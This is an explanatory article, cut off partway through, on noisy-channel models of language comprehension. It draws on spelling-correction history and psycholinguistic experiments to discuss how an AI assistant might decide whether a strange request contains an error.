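# Noisy-channel inference and how AI assistants should interpret garbled requests

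## Garbled requests and the noisy-channel model

An AI assistant sometimes receives words other than the ones the user meant. A user who wants a letter translated into Finnish types "translate this letter into Finish". Another asks aloud for a fifteen-minute timer, and the speech recognition software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty". But an odd request can also be exactly what the user meant, as when someone planning a party for their sourdough starter's tenth birthday types "write a birthday speech for my sourdough starter".

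The translation and the timer are garbled requests because the words received may differ from what the user meant to say, through a slip, a typing error or a recognition error. The sourdough speech is an odd request. The assistant received the words the user intended, and only their literal meaning is unusual. But the wording alone doesn't show which kind of request it is. "Finish" is in the dictionary, fifty minutes is a reasonable length for a timer, and a sincere request for a speech to a jar looks the same as a mangled request for something else. An assistant has to judge whether there was an error using only the words and what it knows about the user and the situation.

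Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, model comprehension as inference over a noisy channel. To interpret a garbled sentence, a listener considers both how likely the speaker was to intend a given meaning and how likely that meaning was to result in the words the listener received. An AI assistant could interpret garbled requests in the same way. Whether it should depends partly on how accurate its guesses are and partly on the consequences of a wrong guess.

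### Where the error enters

A request can go wrong before the user says or types anything. Someone who wants a meeting on Tuesday can mistakenly think of Thursday and say "Thursday" clearly. The meeting can then end up on the wrong day even if every later stage works perfectly.

More often, the person plans the request correctly but mistypes or misspeaks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, give estimates of spelling error rates ranging from 1–2% when people carefully retype printed text to 10–15% in web queries. Requests typed to an assistant are probably closer to web queries. They also cite studies in which 25–40% of spelling errors were themselves valid English words, as "Finish" is, so a dictionary check would miss them.

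Spoken requests pass through automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, which turns speech into text and adds errors. Finally, noise can arise in the reader. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* (Ryskin, Gibson and Kiran, 2025) lists wandering attention as a source of noise, along with speech errors and conversation at the next café table. A person reading quickly can skip a small word. Software that takes in typed text gets the characters as the user sent them, so most of its noise arises before the text reaches it.

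Each source of garbling produces its own kind of mistake. Church and Mercer (1993), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora*, collected typical confusions: a speech recogniser turns "writer" into "rider", a scanner turns "form" into "farm", and a typist turns "government" into "goverment". "Fifteen" is easy to mishear as "fifty" but hard to mistype as "fifty", because the typist would have to replace "een" with "y". Knowing whether the words were spoken, scanned or typed therefore helps a listener judge which errors to suspect.

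### The formula

Noisy-channel inference means working out the intended message by combining how likely each message is with how likely it is to have turned into the words received. In symbols:

P(intended | received) ∝ P(intended) × P(received | intended)

P stands for probability, the vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". For each candidate message, the listener multiplies the two terms on the right, then divides the result by the sum of the products for all candidates, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

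P(intended) is the *prior*, which is how probable a message is given the user, the conversation and the world, before the listener takes the words into account. A request to translate something into Finnish has a much higher prior than a request to translate it into "Finish", because people often want Finnish translations and "Finish" isn't a language.

P(received | intended) is the *noise model*, the listener's estimate of how likely each intended message is to arrive as the words received. The noise can be described in edits, where an edit is one assumed change between the intended and the received words, such as a deletion, an insertion, a substitution or an exchange. Deleting one letter turns "Finnish" into "Finish", which is an easy mistake. Turning "Swedish" into "Finish" would take several edits, so the noise model gives that change a very low probability, however many people want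 Swedish translations.

P(intended | received) is the *posterior*, the probability of each message once the listener has combined the prior and the noise model.

The noise model describes how likely someone with a given intention is to type particular words, and it is easy to get this direction backwards. For example, we can estimate how often people who mean "Finnish" type "Finish" from a large enough collection of typing errors. But the listener wants to know how often people who type "Finish" mean "Finnish", which also depends on the prior.

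The literal reading, the meaning of the words exactly as received, is always one of the candidates. It has a prior like any other message, and the noise model usually favors it heavily because most words arrive intact. Jurafsky and Martin work through an example where another reading is still more probable. A text contains the string "two of thew", and "thew" is a real but very rare word for muscular strength. They assume that writers get a word right 95% of the time, so the noise model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "thew" being written as "thew" and only 0.000007 to "the" being written as "thew". But after "two of", "the" is nearly five million times as probable as "thew", so the product of the prior and the noise probability is about 35 times as large for "the". Jurafsky and Martin add that a lower error rate might make "thew" the more probable reading. On their figures, and if every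 kind of error became rarer in the same proportion, the writer would have to get fewer than about one word in 700 wrong, instead of one in 20.

By the same calculation, the assistant should take the request for a sourdough speech literally. Few people ask for such a thing, so the literal reading has a low prior, but one or two edits wouldn't turn it into a much likelier request. A *repair* means adopting a reading that differs from the literal one because the words seem to contain an error. Here a repair would need several unlikely edits at once, and it would be a *false repair*, since the user meant the request as worded. An assistant that never considered the literal reading would make a false repair every time somebody wanted something strange.

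### From telegraph lines to listeners

The mathematics comes from telecommunications. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, described a communication system as an information source, a transmitter, a channel, a receiver and a destination, with noise disturbing the signal on the way. The receiver had to recover which message the sender had picked from a set of possible ones, and Shannon considered the meaning of the messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

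In one of Shannon's examples, a line carries 0s and 1s in equal numbers and gets one symbol in a hundred wrong. A receiver who sees a 0 can put the probability that the sender sent a 0 at 0.99. Because the two symbols are equally common, the prior favors neither, and the probability depends only on the noise rate. In English, by contrast, some sequences of letters are far more common than others. Shannon pointed out that this redundancy wastes time on a clean telegraph line but lets readers recover the text despite considerable noise on a bad one.

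Engineers first used the prior in machines that recognised print and speech. Jurafsky and Martin trace the combination of a prior with a noise model to work at IBM in 1967 on recognising printed characters. IBM's speech group did the same for spoken language in the 1970s, as Church and Mercer recount. The system the group took over in 1972 matched sounds to words using hand-tuned penalties and bonuses, and it recognised 35% of the test sentences. The group recast the task in Shannon's terms. A speaker intends a text, the channel corrupts it, and the software looks for the text with the highest product of prior and noise model. Once the group estimated those probabilities from recorded data, the figure rose to 82–83%, and by the summer of 1977 it had reached 95%. Some of the improvement came from the data rather than the formula, though the formula gave the group a coherent set of probabilities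 to estimate.

Church and Mercer also illustrate why sound alone isn't enough to identify a word. In many American dialects, "writer" and "rider" sound nearly identical, so listeners hear "writer" in "Joe is a rider of novels" and "rider" in "Joe is a writer of horses".

Spelling correction followed around 1990, with a test of whether both halves of the formula are needed. *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model* (Kernighan, Church and Gale, 1990) describes a program that took words rejected by a standard spelling checker, listed the known words one edit away, and ranked them. The prior came from word frequencies in 44 million words of news agency text, and the noise model came from counts of which letters typists drop, add, replace and reverse. For the test, the team gave three human judges 564 misspellings, each with exactly two candidate corrections and a few lines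 of surrounding text. They kept the 332 cases in which at least two judges agreed on one of the candidates.

| Method | Agreement with the judges' majority |
|---|---|
| Prior and noise model together | 87% |
| Noise model alone | 80% |
| Prior alone | 77% |
| First candidate in alphabetical order | 52% |

Each half does much better than alphabetical order, and the two together beat either one. The individual judges still did better than the program, at 97% to 99%, probably in large part because they could see the sentence. The program's prior contained only word frequencies. Given the typo "acress", it put "acres" at 45%, "actress" at 37% and "across" at 18%. The original passage was about a "stellar and versatile acress" with a "combination of sass and glamour", so the writer very probably meant "actress". Church and Gale (1991), in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, added the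 neighbouring words to the calculation and got a significant improvement, but only when they estimated the context probabilities very carefully.

In about a fifth of the 564 cases in the 1990 paper, the judges decided that the author had intended the word as typed, such as "acquirees" in a story about company takeovers. This number is less famous but more relevant to assistants. The program could not return that answer because it received only words that the spelling checker had already rejected, and its list of candidates did not include the word as typed. The false repair was built into the design, so no improvement in the prior or the noise model would have removed it.

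Psycholinguists later took up the model. Most theories of sentence comprehension had assumed that listeners know exactly which words they received and only have to work out how they fit together. Levy (2008), in *A noisy-channel model of rational human sentence comprehension under uncertain input*, dropped that assumption. In Levy's model, the probability of a change to a word shrinks exponentially with the number of letters that differ. The listener compares the sentence received with similar sentences, and prior expectations can override the input even when it is completely grammatical. Spelling correction, by contrast, usually deals with visible errors. Levy also suggested that a fuller noise model could include swapped words and even well-formed utterances that the speaker did not intend. Such a model would cover a user who says "Thursday" but means "Tuesday".

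The standard example in this literature is "The mother gave the candle the daughter". The sentence is grammatical but implausible, because a speaker is very unlikely to intend its literal meaning, that the candle received the daughter. Many readers nonetheless answer questions about it as if the daughter had received the candle, which Ryskin and colleagues explain as an inference that a "to" has dropped out. Researchers have firmly established that people arrive at such readings, but they still dispute what produces them, as the introduction to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* makes clear.

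### A timer for fifty minutes

An invented example shows how the two terms trade off. The assistant receives "set a timer for fifty minutes" while the user's screen shows a recipe that says to bake for 15 minutes. Assume the user says what they mean, so only the speech recogniser can err.

With that recipe open, let the prior be 0.90 that the user wants fifteen minutes and 0.02 that the user wants fifty. The remaining 0.08 covers every other duration, and the example ignores it on the assumption that the others almost never arrive as "fifty". For the noise model, let the recogniser deliver "fifty" 5% of the time when the user says "fifteen", and 95% of the time when the user says "fifty". (Those two figures add up to 1 by accident. They describe two different suppositions about what the user said, and nothing forces them to.)

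The product for fifteen is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the product for fifty is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. Fifteen accounts for about 70% of the total, 0.064, so the user probably said "fifteen", even though the assistant received "fifty" from a recogniser that is usually right.

If the recipe is closed, we can assume priors of 0.05 for fifteen minutes and 0.03 for fifty, since fifteen is a common timer length and fifty is slightly less common. The recogniser is unchanged.

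| Situation | Intended | Prior | Chance of arriving as "fifty" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe open | fifteen | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 70% |
| Recipe open | fifty | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 | 30% |
| No recipe | fifteen | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 8% |
| No recipe | fifty | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.0285 | 92% |

These numbers are illustrative rather than measured, but real ones would interact in the same way. The recogniser's output favours "fifty" by 19 to 1, so repairing it to "fifteen" is the better bet only when the prior favours "fifteen" by more than 19 to 1. The prior favours "fifteen" by 45 to 1 when the recipe is open, but by only 5 to 3 without it.

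The result is just as sensitive to the noise model. If a better recogniser turned "fifteen" into "fifty" only once in a hundred times, the probability of "fifteen" with the recipe still open would drop from 70% to about 32%, making the literal reading more likely. An assistant that still assumed the old error rate would therefore overcorrect.

The recipe does all this without changing a word of the request. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, prove something general about such cases. They split the uncertainty that an utterance leaves about its meaning into two parts:

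H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

M is the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. H measures uncertainty, so the left side is the uncertainty about the meaning for a listener who has only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the listener also has the context, and the second is the uncertainty that only the context can remove. From this, the paper derives a limit on how often any system can recover the intended meaning from the words alone, and more training text does not raise that limit.

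Their model assumes that speaker and listener share the context, which is often false for an assistant. If the recipe is in a book on the kitchen counter, the user's intention is the same as before, but an assistant without a camera has to use the priors for the case with no recipe. It will give fifteen minutes a probability of 8% and be confidently wrong, which may baffle a user who knows the recipe is there.

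The calculation so far estimates what the user probably meant, but a posterior of 70% does not settle what the assistant should do. Designers of spelling software faced the same problem. The plain noisy-channel method tends to replace rare but correct words, such as names, with more common ones, so some systems described by Jurafsky and Martin offer a correction only when its probability exceeds that of the typed word by a set margin. A separate program often decides whether to change the word automatically or merely flag it. Similarly, an assistant with a 70% reading could set the timer for fifteen minutes, with or without telling the user, or it could ask. The choice depends on how bad a ruined dinner would be compared with an unnecessary question, which the formula does not take into account.

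## Which implausible sentences listeners repair

The timer calculation assumed a listener who multiplies a prior by a noise probability. People don't do this consciously, but their answers to questions about implausible sentences might still follow the same pattern. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, derived four predictions from the formula and tested them:

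- People should repair an implausible sentence more often when a plausible one is only a small edit away.
- They should assume that a word dropped out more readily than that a word slipped in.
- They should repair more when they have reason to think the channel is noisy.
- They should repair less when implausible sentences are common, because the speaker may then mean them.

Participants read a sentence and answered a yes-or-no question about it. After "The mother gave the candle the daughter", the question was "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" Participants who answered "yes" had repaired the sentence. After "The ball kicked the girl", the question was "Did the ball kick something/someone?", and participants who answered "yes" had read the sentence literally.

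### Counting the edits

All four predictions held. For the first, Gibson's lecture slides, *Language processing over a noisy channel*, report that overall, participants read implausible sentences literally 93.4% of the time when a repair needed two edits and 56.1% of the time when it needed one.

Later papers give the rates for particular sentence types. *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the figures for kicking, *It's not What You Say but How You Say It* (Poliak) gives those for jumping, and *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* gives those for the candle.

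| Sentence received | Error that would explain it | Read literally |
|---|---|---|
| The ball kicked the girl | "was" and "by" dropped out | 98.6% |
| The girl was kicked by the ball | "was" and "by" slipped in | 96.8% |
| The table jumped onto the cat | "onto" dropped out in one place and slipped in at another | 94.1% |
| Onto the cat jumped the table | the same, in the other direction | 84.8% |
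| The mother gave the daughter to the candle | "to" slipped in | about 60% |
| The mother gave the candle the daughter | "to" dropped out | about 50% |

Participants read the plausible versions of the candle sentences literally nearly 100% of the time, so they had no general trouble with the grammar. Implausibility alone doesn't explain the pattern either, because hardly anyone repaired the sentence about a ball kicking a girl, which is at least as strange as a candle receiving a daughter.

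The two jumping sentences need the same edits, but participants repaired the second more often. Poliak attributes this to word order. English speakers rarely begin a sentence with "Onto the cat", so the literal reading has a low prior because of both its form and its meaning.

### Why a missing word is the better guess

Across the three sentence types with one-word repairs, participants kept the literal reading 46.0% of the time when a word seemed to be missing and 66.1% when a word seemed to have been added. Gibson and his co-authors had predicted this difference from the Bayesian "size principle". If a process can produce many results, each one gets only a small share of the probability.

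Suppose a speaker intends "The mother gave the candle to the daughter" and drops one word at random. The sentence has eight words, so the chance of losing "to" is 1 in 8. Now suppose the speaker intends "The mother gave the daughter the candle" and adds a word at random. The added word could go in any of eight places and could be any word the speaker knows. Even if the speaker knew only 100 words, the chance of "to" landing just before "the candle" would be 1 in 800.

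If a speaker makes each kind of slip once in a hundred sentences, the noise model gives the first error a probability of 1 in 800 and the second 1 in 80,000. Because the literal message nearly always arrives intact, a repair is more likely to be correct only if the plausible message was, beforehand, more than about 800 times as probable as the literal one in the first case, and about 80,000 times in the second.

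These numbers are invented, and the real preference looks much weaker. If the participants' answers reflected their posteriors, and the priors were equal in the two cases, 46.0% and 66.1% imply that they considered a dropped word only about 2.3 times as likely as an added one. Perhaps people expect stray words to fit the context rather than come at random from the whole dictionary. After "gave the daughter", a stray "to" is a much more natural slip than "seldom".

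### Errors and nonsense nearby

To test the third prediction, the researchers kept the implausible sentences unchanged but put errors into 30 of the 60 filler sentences: ten got an extra function word (a small grammatical word such as "to" or "by"), ten lost one, and ten had nearby words swapped. Literal readings of the implausible sentences with one-word repairs fell from 56.1% to 42.7%. In terms of the formula, participants had raised their estimate of the noise and so relied more on the prior.

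The fourth prediction is that people who see more implausible sentences will raise their prior for them, and so will more often believe that the writer meant what the sentence says. In the original experiments, each participant saw 10 implausible sentences among 80. In another set, the researchers raised this to 50 among 160, and literal readings rose from 56.1% to 72.6%.

That comparison had two weaknesses. The second set was also twice as long, so participants might have changed their habits over the longer session. Each set also had different participants, who may have approached the task differently. Chen, Washington and Gibson (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Semantic Knowledge in Noisy Channel Interpretation*, controlled for both problems and still found that people who saw more implausible sentences read them literally more often.

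### Words that change places

The 2013 noise model contained only deletions and insertions, but speakers also swap parts of what they say, as in "coat-thrutting" for "throat-cutting". Poppels and Levy (2016), in *Structure-sensitive Noise Inference*, tested whether people allow for swapped words, using sentences such as "The package fell from the floor to the table". Swapping "from" and "to" makes the sentence plausible. With only deletions and insertions, the same repair takes four edits, and the 2013 results suggest that almost nobody would make it.

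Participants repaired these sentences on 31–37% of trials. Poppels and Levy also repeated three of the 2013 experiments and got largely the same results. Participants again almost never repaired "The ball kicked the girl", which is hard to explain with a simple theory of exchanges, because swapping "ball" and "girl" would fix the sentence in one step. People seem to consider some swaps and not others.

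Word order gives a clue about which words participants swapped. In the samples of English that Poppels and Levy checked, more than 90% of sentences with both a "from" phrase and a "to" phrase put "from" first. Participants were slightly more likely to repair implausible sentences with the rarer order, such as "fell to the table from the floor", than ones with the common order. Swapping the prepositions restores the common order, but swapping the nouns doesn't, so participants were probably swapping prepositions at least some of the time.

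Zhan and colleagues considered another explanation, that listeners rarely assume a speaker has swapped two nouns across the main verb. A speaker who has started to say "the ball kicked" would probably notice the mistake, since balls don't kick. Mandarin allows a test of this because its passive puts both nouns before the main verb, separated by the marker *bei*. In Mandarin, listeners can therefore repair "Grandma was broken by the bowl" by swapping two nouns on the same side of the verb, while repairing "The bowl broke Grandma" requires a swap across it.

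The researchers gave such sentences to 219 readers and, in a second experiment, played recordings of them to 194 listeners. Readers took the active sentences literally 64.3% of the time and the passives 57.6%. For listeners the figures were 79.6% and 74.9%, a difference that was not statistically reliable. A second pair of sentence types, about salt dissolving in water, showed a clearer effect in the same direction. But the verb explanation is still disputed, and *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* reports German experiments in which an intervening main verb made no difference.

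Mandarin speakers repaired the active and passive sentences far more often than English speakers had. Zhan and colleagues suggest that Mandarin speakers rely more on which noun refers to something living, and less on word order alone. The lack of spaces between words in written Chinese may help explain why readers made more repairs than listeners.

The broad ranking was the same as in English, with one-word repairs the most common and swaps across a main verb the least, but the preference for missing words over added ones did not appear. The team later learned that some other native speakers accept the Mandarin equivalent of "Laolin paid fifty yuan the cleaner" as an ordinary way to say that the cleaner got the money, so speakers like these may not have repaired anything. An assistant could likewise mistake a user's dialect for an error.

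### Repairs to sensible sentences

Sentences in which a candle receives a daughter are odd, so participants may guess that the experimenter wants a sensible answer and give one, regardless of what they would do in a conversation. Poliak's Russian study avoids this problem by using only plausible sentences.

Russian word endings help show who did what, so speakers can change the word order. The usual order is subject, verb, object, found in about 84% of clauses in one count, compared with about 9% for object, verb, subject. The study used foreign names that take no endings, so the verb's ending was the only grammatical clue to the subject. "Rachel uvidel Charlie" has the masculine form of "saw", so it means that Charlie saw Rachel. But the writer may have meant "Rachel uvidela Charlie" (Rachel saw Charlie), which follows the usual order, and dropped the final "a" from the verb.

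Both readings are equally sensible, so only the frequency of the word order favors the repair. The first experiment had 39 participants and the second had 241, about half of whom saw fillers with errors.

| Error that would explain the unusual order | First experiment, read literally | Second experiment, clean fillers | Second experiment, fillers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ending | 55.8% | 65.9% | 49.7% |
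| Added ending | 68.6% | 73.6% | 57.4% |
| Wrong ending | 78.8% | 85.4% | 72.9% |

Participants read sentences in the usual order literally at least 96% of the time. For sentences in other orders, they assumed a missing ending most readily, then an added one, then a wrong one, as the theory predicts. A wrong ending is the hardest error to assume because it combines a deletion with an insertion. Participants again made more repairs when the filler sentences contained errors. These effects appeared without implausible sentences, so it is difficult to dismiss the English results as a product of implausibility.

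A different objection also applies to the Russian study. Fang (2023), in *Alternative theories to (and evidence for) Gibson et al. (2013)’s Noisy-Channel Inference*, points out that the 2013 account assumes people see the sentence correctly and then reason about the speaker's mistake. But reading is error-prone, and participants may have misread the sentence. Fang adds that these experiments had no real speaker and no conversation, so it is unclear whose intention participants were supposed to recover.

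The objection matters for assistants because they receive every character of a typed request. If misreading explains many of the repairs people make, an assistant would make fewer of them. The effect of the surrounding sentences doesn't rule out misreading, since people might read more carefully once they notice that many sentences are strange.

Measurements during reading are more informative. Poliak describes recordings of brain activity from people reading sentences such as "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote", where the similar word "anecdote" would make sense. Words like "antidote" produced a weaker response of the kind associated with unexpected meanings, and a stronger response of a kind associated with errors in form, than words with no such alternative. The response associated with errors in form was also larger when the two words were more alike. Readers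 who had misread "antidote" as "anecdote" would have had no error to respond to. So people seem able to register an error and still take the intended meaning, at least for single words.

### Predicting the strength of an illusion

Most of these experiments compare broad categories, such as one edit against two. The formula should also predict finer differences, but that requires numerical estimates of the prior and the noise model. Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, did this for a famous kind of bad sentence, such as "More students have been to Russia than I have." Most people accept the sentence until they try to say what it means and find that "I" gives no second number to compare with the number of students.

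In the first experiment, 494 people rated how natural such sentences sounded. Versions ending in "than I have" scored as well as sensible control sentences, and those ending in "than we have" scored slightly worse. Versions ending in "than the teachers have" scored clearly below their controls, and those ending in "than the teacher has" scored furthest below. Earlier theories had not predicted this gradation.

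In the second experiment, 199 people corrected the sentences using as few edits as they could. About 80% of the corrections made sense. The most common kind moved "more", giving sentences like "Students have been to Russia more than I have", which compares how often people went. The corrections gave the researchers a list of messages a speaker might have intended, so they didn't have to invent one.

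They then estimated each correction's posterior probability by multiplying its prior by its probability under the noise model and dividing by the probability of the sentence received. They took the prior and the probability of the received sentence from GPT-2 Small, a language model (a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words), and repeated the analysis with OPT, a larger model. For the noise model, they set the probability proportional to e^(−*d*), where *d* is the number of word edits between the correction and the original. Each extra edit therefore multiplies the probability by about 0.37, so a correction two edits away needs a prior about 2.7 times as high to have the same posterior as a correction one edit away.

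The average of these posteriors over a sentence's sensible corrections predicted how natural people had found the sentence, even after the researchers accounted for the sentence's own probability, its place in the session and the rating of its control. With both language models, the average predicted the ratings better than the single most probable correction did. People may find a sentence acceptable because several sensible messages are close to it, without having settled on any of them. If so, the fact that a request sounds fine is weak evidence that it has one clear meaning.

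The noise model here is crude. It penalizes a missing word and an added word equally, which the other experiments suggest is wrong. The researchers call its exponential form a mathematical convenience. Their instructions also reminded the people making corrections of the different uses of "more", which may have steered them toward moving it. The predictions still worked, which suggests that even rough estimates of the two terms are useful.

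### From test sentences to requests

As in the timer example, a repair is the more probable reading only when the prior favors it by a larger ratio than the noise model favors the literal reading. The first ratio measures how much more plausible the repair is, and the second measures how unlikely the error it assumes is. In principle, a very large gain in plausibility can outweigh a very unlikely error, but the people in these experiments seldom accepted such repairs, so in practice a repair needs both a large gain and a fairly likely error.

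"Send the invoice the client" needs only the word "to", and adding it makes the request much more plausible, since nobody wants to deliver a client to an invoice. "Book a table for eight at two" offers no such gain. Swapping the numbers would produce a more common booking, but a late lunch for eight is ordinary, and an assistant that made the swap would leave six people without seats.

"Write a story in which the ball kicks the girl" is a poor candidate for repair, because the repair requires swapping two nouns across a verb, an error English speakers almost never assumed. Repair also adds less plausibility here than it would in a news report. Strange events are common in stories, so the literal reading has a higher prior, as it did for participants who had already read dozens of implausible sentences.

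The percentages are a poor guide to how often an assistant should make repairs. Nobody was using the test sentences to communicate, so they had no intended meaning to recover, and Poliak deliberately calls the answers "literal" and "non-literal" rather than right and wrong. Even for the sentence about the candle and the daughter, which a small edit makes far more plausible, about half the answers were literal. A user who typed that sentence would have had a particular meaning in mind, and an assistant could check its guess against what the user said next.

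## How the speaker, the setting and the task change what listeners infer

Readers are more likely to repair a sentence when the sentences around it contain errors. They may raise a single estimate of how often errors occur, or they may learn which kinds of errors to expect. The difference matters when a speaker's errors have a pattern. For example, native speakers of Russian tend to leave out articles in English, as in "We had nice time at beach". Someone who has heard a few such sentences has good reason to expect more missing words, but little reason to expect swapped ones.

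### Learning which errors to expect

Ryskin, Futrell and colleagues tested the two possibilities in *Comprehenders Model the Nature of Noise in the Environment* (2018). They gave people 95 sentences, described them as transcripts of someone's speech that might contain errors, and asked them to retype each one, changing it if they thought the speaker had intended something different. Fifteen were implausible test sentences, 60 were fillers without errors, and the other 20 differed between groups. One group saw missing words ("in the nick time"), another saw extra words ("to in the nick of time") and a third saw swapped words ("in the time of nick"). A fourth group saw all three kinds of error, and a fifth saw none. The first experiment had 293 participants, and a larger repeat had 880.

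In the larger experiment, people who had seen sentences with missing words had nearly four times the odds of correcting a test sentence by adding a word, compared with people who had seen the mixture of errors. People who had seen sentences with swapped words had more than twice the odds of correcting by swapping. The mixture contained as many errors, so a single overall error rate can't explain these differences.

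Seeing extra words made people add more words. It did not reliably make them delete more in the main analysis, although a follow-up analysis found an effect. Ryskin and colleagues speculate that people blamed a hasty typist for both missing and extra words, and an inattentive speaker for swaps. If so, participants were judging where in the channel the errors arose as well as their form.

An assistant could learn in the same way. If a user keeps dropping small words, a missing "to" is more likely in "Send the invoice the client". But that habit is very weak evidence of whether they swapped the numbers in "Book a table for eight at two".

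### Accents, age and aphasia

A speaker's accent can change what listeners infer from the same sentence. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review a 2017 study by Gibson and co-authors in which listeners heard implausible sentences in either native English or a strong foreign accent. The listeners answered questions according to what they thought the speaker intended. They made more repairs for the accented speaker, but only when a single edit was enough. The accent made no difference to how often they repaired sentences like "The ball kicked the girl", which need more than one edit.

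Listeners also seem to know which errors go with which accent. In a 2019 study by Caffarra and Martin, native Spanish listeners heard Spanish and British speakers make two kinds of grammatical error. English speakers of Spanish persistently get an article's gender wrong ("la color" for "el color"), but much less often put a plural article before a singular noun ("los color"). When native speakers made the errors, both kinds produced a brain response that researchers commonly associate with repair. When British speakers made them, only the number error produced that response, and it came later. The listeners apparently did not try to repair the error they expected from British speakers.

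Listeners who trust a speaker's words less can misunderstand a correct word. Wu and Cai describe a 2015 experiment by Lev-Ari in which listeners clicked on pictures as a speaker named them. After naming a witch, a man on a magic carpet and Santa, the speaker said "click the ferry". In the local dialect this sounds the same as "click the fairy", and the screen showed a ferry and a mermaid but no fairy. Listeners chose the mermaid more often when the speaker was non-native. Their expectations led them to the wrong picture, although the speaker had used the right word. An assistant that trusted the words less whenever it detected an accent would risk the same mistake with users who had said exactly what they meant.

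Listeners also differ in how readily they infer an error. *Eye-movements during reading and noisy-channel inference making* (Cutter, Paterson and Filik, 2024) compared 48 readers aged 18–26 with 52 aged 65–87. When a "to" seemed to be missing, the younger readers gave literal answers 65% of the time and the older ones 53%. When there seemed to be an extra "to", the figures were 84% and 77%. Both groups answered about 90% of the questions about plausible sentences correctly. The older readers had weaker eyesight and scored higher on verbal comprehension, so they may have expected more noise, relied on stronger priors, or both.

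Some people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, rely heavily on plausibility to work out who did what in a sentence. Researchers once took this as a sign that these people had lost grammatical knowledge. The noisy-channel explanation is that they still use grammar but expect more errors, perhaps because they often mishear or misread, or because they make errors themselves.

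Ryskin and colleagues tested 28 people with aphasia and a comparison group of 19 people of roughly similar age, whereas earlier studies of this idea had only 8 and 16 participants with aphasia. Everyone could reread the sentences for as long as they liked, which reduced the demands on memory. When the surrounding sentences had no errors, the comparison group gave literal answers 52% of the time when a word seemed to be missing, 68% when one seemed to have been added, and 95% when two seemed to have been swapped. People with aphasia gave fewer literal answers overall but showed broadly the same ranking, which would be surprising if they could no longer use the grammar.

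Guessing complicates the comparison, because sixteen of the participants with aphasia did no better than chance on questions about ordinary sentences. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to estimate how often each person guessed, and still found moderate evidence that people with aphasia made more repairs. Errors in the surrounding sentences lowered the comparison group's rate of literal answers to 44%, 50% and 83%. The errors had no clear effect on people with aphasia, but the data were too limited to show whether the groups differed in this respect.

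People without aphasia also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Some gave literal answers almost every time and others almost never did. A rate of 50% can therefore come from a mix of these two kinds of people rather than from listeners who each switch between readings, and an assistant that made repairs half the time would match neither kind.

### A model of one conversation partner

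Wu and Cai propose that a listener keeps a model of each conversation partner, with beliefs about their identity, fidelity and knowledge. *Identity* includes traits such as age and dialect, which affect what the partner is likely to mean and how they usually phrase it. *Fidelity* is how reliably the partner's words match their meaning. *Knowledge* is how closely the partner's messages match what a knowledgeable person of that identity would mean. The listener bases the prior on identity and knowledge, and the noise model on identity and fidelity.

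They write fidelity as a number between 0 and 1, Φ, which mixes two possibilities:

P(received | intended) = Φ × F + (1 − Φ) × R

F is the probability of the received words if the partner expresses the message in close to their usual way. R is the probability of those words if they are produced at random. When Φ is 0.9, nine in ten utterances are close to the usual form.

In Wu and Cai's illustration, a partner with a fidelity of 0.92 says something that has a literal reading and a nearby alternative. The noise model favors the literal reading by about 70 to 1. If fidelity falls to 0.18, it favors the literal reading by only 4 to 1. Suppose the prior favors the alternative by 20 to 1. The listener should then give the alternative a probability of about 22% for the first partner and 83% for the second. (A fidelity of 0.18 would mean that four utterances in five came out at random, so real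 differences between speakers should be much smaller.)

Doubts about a speaker's knowledge are a reason to make fewer repairs, whereas doubts about their wording are a reason to make more. If an experienced physician says something medically nonsensical, the listener has good reason to suspect a slip, but a first-year medical student is more likely to have meant it. If the listener thinks the speaker knows nothing at all, every message is equally likely in advance, so there is no better message to repair toward.

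Listeners may interpret a message differently when they think it comes from a child. In a 2025 study by Mayn and co-authors, adults had to interpret the message "red" when they could see a red square, a red triangle and a third object. The sender could have said "triangle" but had no word for "square", so a sender who reasoned carefully would have used "red" for the square. Adults put less weight on the square when they thought the sender was four years old. Wu and Cai predict that an absurd remark will surprise listeners less when it comes from a young child, though none of the studies they review tested this. If they are right, an assistant should be slower to repair an absurd request from a child, who may well mean it.

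The model also distinguishes unreliable speakers from reliable speakers who use words differently. A British speaker who calls the cover of a car engine a "bonnet" and an American speaker who uses the word for a hat are both consistent, so neither has low fidelity. An assistant that treated the British usage as an error would needlessly lower its trust in everything else the user typed.

The division into three beliefs is still a conjecture. Most of the studies behind it involve beliefs about groups, such as children or people with foreign accents, rather than knowledge of one person built up over time. An assistant that can see a user's earlier requests would often have better evidence about that user than an accent provides.

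### When the task changes the answer

All of this assumes that non-literal answers come from reasoning about errors. The five German experiments in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* partly support that assumption and partly complicate it.

German articles such as "der" and "den" show who did what, so speakers can put the object first. "Der Knochen hat den Dackel gegessen" and "Den Dackel hat der Knochen gegessen" both mean that the bone ate the dachshund. Swapping "der" and "den" makes either sentence sensible. In the object-first sentence, the swap also restores the usual subject-first order, which is nearly seven times as common as object-first order in the German text the researchers checked. The swap therefore raises the prior probability more in that sentence than in the subject-first one.

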